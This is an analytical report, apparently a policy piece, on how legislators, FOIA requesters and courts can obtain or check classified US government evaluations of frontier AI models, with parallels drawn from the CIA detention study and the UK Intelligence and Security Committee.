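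For especially sensitive matters, officials may bypass the full committees. A statute lets the president notify only the "Gang of Eight" about certain covert operations. This group consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. By custom, officials tell only the four committee leaders, known as the "Four Corners", about other sensitive intelligence activities. Officials who wanted to share a benchmark for AI models with only a handful of members would have to rely on custom, because a benchmark is not a covert operation.

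### Briefings and documents

Suppose the Kimi K3 assessment had been secret and an official had told a committee that the model "could not reliably complete" the simulated attack. This would have been true, but it would have left out that the model succeeded once in ten attempts, had a limit on tokens and faced no active defenders. Members briefed orally, without the document, would have learned these details only if the official volunteered them or somebody thought to ask.

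Members who go to a secure reading room see the actual document, but they may have to leave without notes or a copy. If a committee keeps the document, its staff can compare this year's threshold with last year's, or notice that a later briefing contradicts the document.

Agencies can also divide a written report into a public main text and a classified annex. The intelligence committees use annexes for their own legislation. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annex to that bill goes to the appropriations committees and the president, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. For an AI evaluation, the annex could hold the threshold and the scores for each attack technique. The main text should describe the annex's contents in general terms, so that members outside the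 committee know to ask for it.

Classified briefings give voters very little information. Senators had their first classified briefing on AI with Pentagon officials in July 2023. Fox News' *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of 'existential' threat* (2023) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer called it "eye-opening", while Senator Tim Kaine said it had not left him more concerned. Their constituents could not tell which reaction the evidence supported.

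### What Congress asked for in 2026

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide said the briefings covered the models' consequences for critical infrastructure, as well as a White House memo about Chinese copying of American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees the same week. The briefings gave staff early notice, but they came from the companies that built the models and took place before the June order created the classified threshold.

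On June 26, two weeks after news of the halt in CAISI's publications, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He particularly praised its reports on Chinese models. CAISI's two July assessments followed within four weeks, but there is no public evidence that the letter prompted either.

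Five Democratic senators asked for much more on August 3. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials, and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter, which put nine questions:

1. What public process and standards do officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
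2. Which laws allow such restrictions, including on foreign nationals inside the United States?
3. Which agencies and officials evaluate the risk and make the decisions?
4. Can independent experts take part in the benchmarking?
5. How can a company respond with evidence or appeal?
6. What criteria govern imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction, and how do officials distinguish an isolated "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, from an unacceptable capability?
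7. Under what authority do officials ask for changes to a model, and how do they record those requests?
8. How will officials avoid cutting off legitimate users?
9. Could the actions against Anthropic and OpenAI push customers towards Chinese models?

Officials could answer most of these questions without a classified annex, since they concern law, procedure and policy. The senators did not ask for test scores, transcripts or full evaluations, so even a complete reply would not let them check whether a test was any good. They also did not address the letter to the NSA director, who controls the threshold.

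The third question is telling because it came from two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. Two months after the order, they were asking the administration to clarify who made the decisions. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) identifies Warner as the committee's vice chairman, and *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) identifies Gillibrand as a member.

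On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, asked the speaker to hold open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. On September 14, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Republicans also applied pressure. Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* that Senator Todd Young had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

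The 30-day deadline for answering the August letter passed in early September. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking about the industry's influence on the framework, which officials still had not released. Officials may have told senators more in private, but they had not published the process and standards covered in the first question.

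### What officials can refuse

Presidents claim a constitutional power to decide who sees national security secrets, and their lawyers often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Court held that a federal personnel board could not review the merits of that denial. It added that the president's authority over national security information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

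*Egan* strongly supports executive control over employees' clearances but gives much less support for withholding test results from Congress. A broad reading would let a president keep any classified evaluation from Congress, but no committee had requested anything in the case, and the Court described judges as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Officials may not treat the Act as permission to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. They might argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity. That would be a fair argument if the NSA used the results only to advise companies, but a poor one if it also used them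 against foreign networks. Some pending bills would settle the question by specifically requiring reports on AI evaluations.

Agencies sometimes ignore even a specific duty. Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The intelligence committees complained in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* that the group did not exist and that agencies had not answered repeated inquiries.

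A committee can then issue a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents. If an official defies it, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold material under a president's claim of executive privilege, the right to keep some of the executive's communications confidential. The main alternative is a civil lawsuit, which can take so long that a frontier model would be obsolete before it ended. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021, after the presidency had changed hands.

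Moving CAISSI's senior officials to the White House could make it harder for legislators to get the results. Administrations of both parties have argued that a president's close advisers need not testify before Congress at all, but they do not claim this for the head of a Commerce Department office.

Committees can compel companies more easily than they can compel the executive branch. A company has no executive privilege of its own, and trade secrecy is not a general defence against a congressional subpoena. But the executive branch may intervene. In 1976, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had requested wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying. The appeals court declined to rule for either branch and sent them back to negotiate. It later set out a procedure for a judge to examine disputed samples in private.

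A subpoena to OpenAI for the government's classified findings could end in the same kind of bargaining. Officials would struggle to block a subpoena for the company's own test results, which they usually have no power to classify. A committee could also compare those results with the NSA's account.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new majorities take control on January 3, 2027. The five senators who wrote in August were in the minority and could do little more than send a letter. A committee chair can call hearings, begin the subpoena process and hire specialists. Unenforced House subpoenas lapse when the old Congress ends, so the new chairs would have to reissue any they want to keep.

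Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and document requests on model testing from early 2027. It also reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds have already written to Clayton's task force, but they asked for better defences and security standards, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). A committee can press for those without asking to see an evaluation.

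Classified evaluations will have to compete for legislators' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises of investigations, and the latest entries concern the chipmaker Nvidia, its reinstated chief executive and chip exports to China. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Lawyer up': Democrats seize Congress, plot ways to rein in Trump* (2026), party leaders called the cost of living their top priority. Trump also keeps his veto and his authority over classification.

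The new majority will have to decide how much to do in public. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticised the nine private forums that Schumer held for senators in 2023, which left no comprehensive public record. Its criticism is right for hearings on the rules, because a witness can explain the government's legal authority or its definition of a covered model in public. A committee that wants to examine attack techniques also needs a closed session, which it could hold after the public hearing to check the official testimony against the documents.

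### The CIA detention study

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's secret prisons is the best-known example of a committee checking what an agency had told it against the agency's own records. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists abroad and subjected some to waterboarding and other brutal methods. It told only the committee's leaders and a few staff about the interrogations until September 2006, when it briefed the full committee the same day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

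The committee opened a full investigation in March 2009, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of cables, emails and other CIA records. The full report is more than 6,700 pages long. In December 2014 the committee released 525 pages of findings and summary, with redactions, and the rest remains classified.

The records contradicted the briefings on basic facts. The CIA had said it held fewer than 100 people, but the committee counted at least 119 and concluded that at least 26 of them did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. In April 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that interrogators never punched or kicked detainees, but according to CIA records, officers had punched a hooded man as they dragged him along a corridor. The committee also examined 20 prominent cases in which the CIA credited its methods with counterterrorism successes, and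 found the claims wrong in fundamental respects.

The CIA admitted serious failures but denied that it had systematically misled Congress, and said that detainees had provided valuable intelligence. Republican members objected that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. The staff had relied on existing interview records, partly because of a criminal investigation. The lack of new interviews weakens the study's judgements about motive more than its count of prisoners.

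Even a determined committee struggled to get access. Staff had to work in a building the CIA provided, where CIA personnel removed hundreds of documents they had already made available. The White House withheld more than 9,000 others while it considered claiming executive privilege, and never released them. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the computer network. After Republicans won the Senate, the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked President Obama in 2015 to return the executive branch's copies of the full report.

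An AI evaluation is a smaller subject, but its records can be large. Ten attempts at the cyber range with 100 million tokens each could total a billion tokens, or more than a million printed pages. Much of the text would repeat, because a model rereads its earlier work. A member with a paper copy in a reading room could not check that many pages. Committee staff would need the logs on a secure computer, software to search them, and the settings the testers used.

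Staff could start with a sample. If the NSA reported that a model had failed all ten attempts, they could read the end of each attempt's record to see whether the model had run out of ideas, refused to continue, or stopped because the testing software crashed. Only the first would be good evidence of weakness.

### What a legislator who objects can do

A legislator who finds that a public summary misrepresents a secret evaluation cannot simply publish the evaluation. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's mass collection of call records.

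The Senate has a procedure for lawful disclosure. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Intelligence Committee in 1976, allows the committee to vote to publish classified information it holds if publication would serve the public interest. When the executive wants the material kept secret, the committee must consult the Senate's party leaders and notify the president. It may publish after five days unless the president objects personally and in writing, gives reasons, and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The committee, or the two party leaders together, may then refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can approve publication despite the objection.

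The Senate has never used section 8 to publish over a president's objection. For the CIA study, the committee voted to send its summary to the executive branch for declassification, and the two sides negotiated for eight months. Section 8 also requires a majority vote, so a single senator can't use it. It does not cover documents that only the Commerce Committee holds.

The House has a similar rule. In 2018 the Republican majority on its Intelligence Committee voted under that rule to release its own memo criticising the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and Trump declassified it four days later. The Democrats' rebuttal appeared about three weeks after that, with redactions. A majority that releases only its own reading of an AI evaluation could mislead the public as effectively as an agency can, so a committee should publish the minority's views at the same time.

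The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives some protection to a member of Congress who acts alone. Members may not be questioned "in any other Place" about what they say in Congress, so they cannot be prosecuted for a speech on the floor or in a committee. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected him and his aides for what they did at the hearing, but not for their arrangement with a private publisher.

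The clause still lets Congress punish its own members. Each chamber has an ethics committee that can investigate a leak, and each can expel a member by a two-thirds vote. Officials may also stop sharing secrets with a committee they distrust, which would hurt colleagues who followed the rules. A member could reasonably read out a claim from a public summary and say that the classified record does not support it, but reading out a working attack would be hard to defend under any procedure.

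### Channels for cleared employees

Members may never learn that a summary is misleading unless someone involved in the test tells them. For employees and contractors of intelligence agencies, including the NSA, the lawful way to do this is through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), the employee reports an "urgent concern", and the inspector general has 14 days to assess it. If it appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency head's instructions on security.

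An urgent concern includes a serious violation of law, a false statement to Congress or a deliberate withholding of important facts from it, but not a disagreement about policy. An NSA analyst who knew officials had misreported a model's score to a committee would have a strong case, but one who only thought the threshold was too lenient probably would not.

A recent dispute shows how this route can fail. In May 2025, an intelligence employee completed a complaint alleging that officials had restricted the distribution of a secret report for political reasons. The inspector general's office could not decide whether the complaint was credible, and in June it told the employee to obtain security instructions before contacting Congress. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the employee, wrote in February 2026 that the instructions had not arrived after eight months, even though the inspector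 general's office had asked for them at least monthly. By then the inspector general had taken the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who could read it but could not keep it or take notes.

The office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that it had followed the law, which sets no deadline for the instructions. The complaint may have been weak. The inspector general's office later judged one of its two allegations not credible, and a new inspector general doubted that the complaint was an urgent concern. Even so, an agency head can delay direct contact indefinitely under this reading of the law. DeVine notes that the statutes bar judicial review of how an agency handles a complaint.

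CAISSI's staff face a different problem because they do not work for an intelligence agency. Federal personnel law protects many of their disclosures to Congress, but it covers classified information only if the head of a non-intelligence agency classified it and the information does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. The NSA's benchmark does not meet the first condition because the NSA is an intelligence agency. A CAISSI tester who believed that officials had misused the benchmark could go to an inspector general, but would risk losing protection by giving the details directly to the Senate Commerce Committee.

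Cleared employees of AI companies are in an even less certain position. The intelligence rules cover contractors, but a company that voluntarily submits its model for review may not count as one. Its staff may be the only outsiders who know what the government found.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain concentrates this work in the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates the members, the Houses appoint them, and they choose their own chair. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the heads of the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it asks for unless a minister vetoes disclosure on limited grounds. Members are subject to the Official Secrets Act, and their staff have security clearance.

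The committee marks deleted passages in its published reports with asterisks, so readers can see where something is missing. But it must send each report to the prime minister first, and the prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. Parliament has no equivalent of section 8 to overrule this decision. The prime minister can also delay publication. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

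It has also faced the same limits as the Senate when investigating the treatment of detainees. For a 2018 report on British involvement in the mistreatment of prisoners, it reviewed about 40,000 original documents. The government refused to let it question officers directly involved, and the committee ended the inquiry early because it did not think it could reach an authoritative conclusion.

UK AISI is part of the government's science department, so the House of Commons committee that oversees that department usually oversees UK AISI too. That committee has no general right to see secret material. The Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret work by GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, but its authority over other departments depends on an agreement with the prime minister. It has complained for years that governments have failed to update this agreement as security work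 has moved to other departments. If UK AISI designed a test and ran it with GCHQ, the Intelligence and Security Committee might have no clear right to question UK AISI about it.

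## Requesting the records under freedom of information law

Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 and publish whatever it releases, whereas a member of Congress may read a secret evaluation but usually can't publish it. Requesters don't have to be American or give a reason. An agency may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, and must justify each withholding to a judge if the requester sues.

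*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a lawsuit in the federal trial court in Washington, tests whether a requester can use freedom of information law to obtain records about the voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. The lawsuit grew out of an August 2026 request, and as far as is publicly known, no judge has yet ruled on the government's reasons for refusing it.

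### The request

FOIA covers federal agencies but not Congress, the courts, private companies or the president's closest staff. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross heads, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios heads, both count as agencies. The White House Office, where the president's immediate advisers work, is separate, and ONCD's *FOIA and Legal* page says that ONCD does not handle requests for that office's records. If CAISSI's senior officials move to ONCD or OSTP, the public can still request the records they keep there.

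Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, wrote on August 7 to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for six categories of records. Three covered the framework's complete text, the companies involved or considered, and its legal authority. The other three covered the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from exempt material, and the letters asked for those parts too.

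A request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. A request for one finished document is much easier to satisfy than one for everything an agency holds on frontier AI. Protect Democracy left out the classified benchmark and threshold, and its *Complaint* (2026) stated that the group "does not seek classified information", only the framework's text, terms, participants and criteria for access. Neither the NSA nor NIST, CAISI's parent body, is a defendant, so even a complete win would be unlikely to lead to the release of an evaluation report.

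### Expedited handling and the lawsuit

An agency normally has 20 working days to decide what it will release. A requester can ask for expedited processing, and the agency must decide whether to grant it within ten calendar days. An organisation qualifies if it mainly works to inform the public and can show an urgent need to inform people about government activity. To assess urgency, judges consider whether the subject is part of an unfolding story and whether delay would harm a significant interest.

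On August 17 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. ONCD (2026) reported 144 backlogged requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, April to June. It received only 13 new requests that quarter and processed 110. At that pace it could clear the backlog in four or five months, by which time companies would have released several more models.

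The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer within ten days. OSTP told Protect Democracy to send its request another way, which restarted the response period on August 25. Protect Democracy sued over the failure to expedite on September 1, three days before the ordinary deadline for the other agencies. In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to require the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and, by September 30, to hand over the records and give reasons for any withholding.

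Judges rarely grant such orders before deciding a case. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cited exceptions in which the records would soon have lost their value, including requests made before the end of a census and during an impeachment. It argued that Congress faced a similar deadline because legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on were due to expire on September 30. California legislators were also about to vote on AI standards, and State Senator Josh Becker told the court that they could not fit state law to a federal framework they could not read.

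These deadlines were a reasonable argument for speed. But the complaint conceded that the urgency of releasing the framework did not depend on any single date. It came from the steady arrival of new models, each of which might be reviewed under unpublished rules. Delay does real harm in that situation, but the resemblance to the earlier cases is weaker because there is no particular day after which the framework stops being useful.

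### What the government produced

By mid-September OSTP had produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely redacted. They showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions, but they revealed almost nothing about how the government reviews models.

On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records that disclose GOLD EAGLE's terms and were given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who receive early access to models, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September.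 The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because Protect Democracy's lead lawyer had told Marcus she expected a production schedule, and an agency can meet a schedule while claiming exemptions.

The government set out its claims on October 30 in a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington recognised that requesters can hardly contest an agency's decision to withhold documents they have never seen. ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), ONCD withheld all 30 records (60 pages) and said it could not separate any part for release.

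| Withheld records | Dates | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index gave the public a few facts. The framework is only seven pages long. At least five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling companies which partners they had cleared. The government's record of its legal authority is a draft order, and the index contains no finished legal opinion.

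It also contains no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Such a document may not exist, or the agencies may not have found it. Protect Democracy can challenge the search, and the agencies would then have to explain where they looked and which search terms they used. They would only need to show that the search was reasonable, even if it missed something.

### How an unclassified framework became a national security secret

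Exemption 1 protects information that officials have kept secret under an executive order and that is "in fact properly classified". An unclassified document cannot qualify, however sensitive it is.

In August, the framework appeared to be unclassified, judging by the June order's wording and the White House official's remark, which Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) first reported. But in October, ONCD claimed Exemption 1 for it and wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

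Both accounts could be true. The seven pages might contain a few classified passages, such as a figure from the NSA's benchmark. In that case the rest should be releasable, and ONCD's claim that nothing can be separated would be hard to believe. The official may also have been careless, and an anonymous remark to a reporter does not declassify anything.

Officials may instead have classified the framework after August 7. President Obama's classification order allows this even when a FOIA request is pending, but each document must be classified individually, with the personal participation or under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or the senior official responsible for classification. A judge could ask who made the decision, when, and what damage that person had identified.

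The government would also have to explain the August 4 meeting at which it reviewed the framework with AI companies. Some company employees hold security clearances, so the framework could still have been classified. But ONCD's phrase "grave damage" is close to the standard for Top Secret, and it would be surprising for officials to bring a Top Secret document to a staff-level meeting with industry.

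Protect Democracy's September filings do not answer the Exemption 1 claim because the government had not yet made it. In them, the group relied on the June order, the official's remark and the fact that companies had seen the text. If the judge accepts that the whole framework is classified, government lawyers can cite the group's statement that it was not seeking classified information and argue that it never asked for the framework.

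### The other exemptions

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical signs of an attack and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The Act would easily cover a company's report of an unrepaired flaw, but it fits a framework that officials wrote and gave to companies much less well. ONCD would have to explain which parts of the framework either came from companies or describe the kind of defensive measure the Act covers.

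Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. According to the index, the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. This is one of the government's better claims because, since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, information normally counts as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of confidentiality. An agency must usually notify the company before releasing such information, and the company can sue to block the release.

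But besides receiving a list, the government decided which organisations could have access, and its own approvals are not information it obtained from a company. A judge could let it withhold customers' names but order it to release the selection criteria, if they appear in the messages. The judge might also order it to release the name of a partner that has announced its early access, because that name would no longer be confidential.

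Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that a court would treat as privileged in an ordinary lawsuit. The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts that precede a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice. Both privileges could apply to the draft executive order, which dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

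The privileges fit the framework less well. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August deadline, and a finished rule is not advice about what the rule should be. Courts have also long refused to let agencies use the deliberative process privilege to keep "secret law", meaning rules that they apply to the public. The government's best answer is that the text was still changing. Forlini (2026) described the version companies reviewed on August 4 as the current draft, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy had said the document was evolving. That argument weakened once companies began submitting models under the framework, as OpenAI had done by September.

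Showing the framework to companies also weakens the government's case for withholding it under Exemption 5, which protects documents that stay within or between agencies but does not normally cover those shared with outsiders who have their own interests in the decision.

ONCD also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which covers documents that the president or close advisers sought or received while making decisions. Agencies can assert this privilege under Exemption 5, and it can protect final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and went too far when he told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege". But in 2013 a judge in the same Washington court rejected the privilege for an unclassified presidential directive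 on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely within the government. The AI framework went to private companies as well.

### Refusing to confirm that records exist

Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that it has records, because either answer would reveal protected information. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this response when a journalist asked for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press.

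An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, which is known as a Glomar response. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) did not do this, and its index confirms that the framework exists. The NSA could well give a Glomar response if asked for its evaluation of a named, unreleased model. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington let the NSA refuse to confirm or deny that it had records of working with Google after a cyberattack on the company. The court relied on a 1959 statute that protects information about the NSA's functions and activities. Because that statute comes under Exemption 3, the agency did not have to prove that the information was classified.

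A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already officially acknowledged the fact in question. In 2013 the same appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had discussed the strikes in public. Altman's statement that OpenAI submitted Astra for review probably would not count as official acknowledgment, because he speaks for a company rather than the government. A short official notice that a review took place would prevent an agency from giving a Glomar response for that model, without revealing the findings.

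### How far judges defer

In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not question a record's classification in a FOIA case. The next year, Congress overrode President Gerald Ford's veto and gave judges the power to read classified records in private (in camera review) and decide whether an exemption applies.

Judges seldom use that power fully. Most FOIA cases end in summary judgment, a ruling on written evidence without a trial. The agency supplements its index with sworn declarations from officials who know the material. If a declaration gives a specific account of how disclosure would cause harm, and that account is logical or plausible and nothing in the record contradicts it, the judge will normally accept it. The judge does not ask whether classifying the document was wise.

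A 2025 decision by Judge Christopher Cooper in the same Washington court shows what a declaration needs to contain. The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability had requested records about intelligence agencies' purchases of Americans' private data. Neither side won completely, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

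Judge Cooper accepted Exemptions 1 and 3 for parts of a working group's minutes and an email involving the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had released other parts and explained that the hidden passages could identify sources and show adversaries how it analysed commercial data. Cooper rejected the same exemptions for two paragraphs and an 11-page chain of talking points and recommendations, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had used "boilerplate" that restated the law without describing the documents or the particular harm of releasing them.

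He also rejected a deliberative process claim for three of those pages, partly because the agency had not said whether officials later adopted the recommendations. Since 2016, an agency claiming this privilege must also show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, and the general warning that candid discussion might suffer did not meet that requirement. He upheld the attorney-client privilege for three other pages, which recorded a request for legal advice and the reply.

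An agency that loses on these grounds does not necessarily have to release anything. Cooper ordered a more detailed affidavit on several of the disputed pages, which gave the government a second chance to justify withholding them. He asked for another on a senator's letter because he couldn't tell whether the FBI was hiding investigative techniques or its interpretation of a surveillance law, and that interpretation might have been secret law.

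The requester also argued that the government had waived its exemptions by publishing a policy on the same subject. Cooper disagreed, because nothing showed that the published information matched what the agencies had withheld. The same rule will limit what Protect Democracy can gain from the June order, which reveals only its own requirements, and from press reports about the framework, because a leak to a reporter is not an official disclosure.

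The claim to withhold all seven pages of the framework looks vulnerable in light of Cooper's decision. ONCD must explain what makes the text sensitive and why it cannot release even a sentence that repeats the published order. It might do so in the fuller declarations it would file at summary judgment. If those remain vague or conflict with what the official told Axios, in camera review would be a sensible next step. Judges are more willing to read records themselves when there are few of them, and a judge could read this document in half an hour. Its markings would show which paragraphs officials had classified.

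When a judge reads the document privately, the judge doesn't hear from anyone on the requester's side who has read it. This weakness matters little when the judge is deciding whether a page contains rules or a classified figure, but it would matter much more for an attack technique, because few judges could tell on their own whether publishing it would help a hacker.

Even a successful case may take too long. In *James Madison Project v. Office of Director*, another suit against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its opinion in March 2024, nearly two years after the government filed its answer. Cooper's decision came about three years after that case began. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the AI framework in early November, and none is publicly known since. If this case moves at a similar pace, the current framework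 may be obsolete before the public can read it.

### What to ask for

FOIA works best for finding out the rules of a review, which organisations take part and what legal authority officials rely on. A requester should ask for final documents and the criteria behind decisions, since drafts, legal advice and customer lists have stronger protection. It also helps to ask for any later version of a rule, in case officials claim the first was only a draft.

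Test items are much harder to get. The NSA can protect its benchmark through both classification and its 1959 statute. CAISI's private questions are less clearly protected, because they are unclassified and FOIA has no exemption written for AI test questions. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold material that might help people evade the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2011, in a case about maps of a naval explosives store, and noted that the government could classify such information instead. If CAISI cannot protect its questions in another way, FOIA gives officials a reason to classify them, even though releasing them would only spoil a test.

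Scores are also hard to obtain, though some are harder than others. Results from the classified benchmark will usually remain secret. A requester has a better chance of getting CAISSI's own unclassified scores for a model already on sale, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. A confidentiality agreement does not by itself exempt a record from FOIA, although the company could object that the scores reveal its trade secrets. The request for these scores would have to go to NIST.

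### Britain's security exemptions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI because it belongs to a government department. The Act does not cover GCHQ. Section 23 also exempts information that any department holds if it came directly or indirectly from GCHQ or another listed security body, or relates to one. The department does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm or weigh the public interest. If UK AISI and GCHQ ran a test together, section 23 could therefore exempt most of the records.

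For other sensitive material, section 24 lets a department withhold information when national security requires it, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Unlike the American Exemption 1, section 24 does not require the document to be formally classified. Under either section, the department may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information. A requester can complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal. For a test that UK AISI ran without GCHQ, the requester could argue that the public's need to know outweighs a real security risk. Exemption 1 does not require an American judge to consider that argument.

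## Relying on secret results in other court cases

Someone who sues under FOIA wants a record made public. In other lawsuits, people need a secret test result to challenge a government order or win damages, and a judge may decide the case even though one side has never seen it.

Suppose an agency orders a developer to withdraw a model because of a classified test. Later, hackers use the same model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues the developer and asks for the test as evidence. The developer has a constitutional right to some explanation, but the patient may get none.

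### A developer ordered to withdraw its model

Suppose first that the agency acts under a law that allows ordinary court review. The order may surprise the developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the secret threshold.

| Step | Who sees the full result | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA tests the model | NSA staff and the officials they inform | Possibly nothing, unless officials choose to brief its cleared staff |
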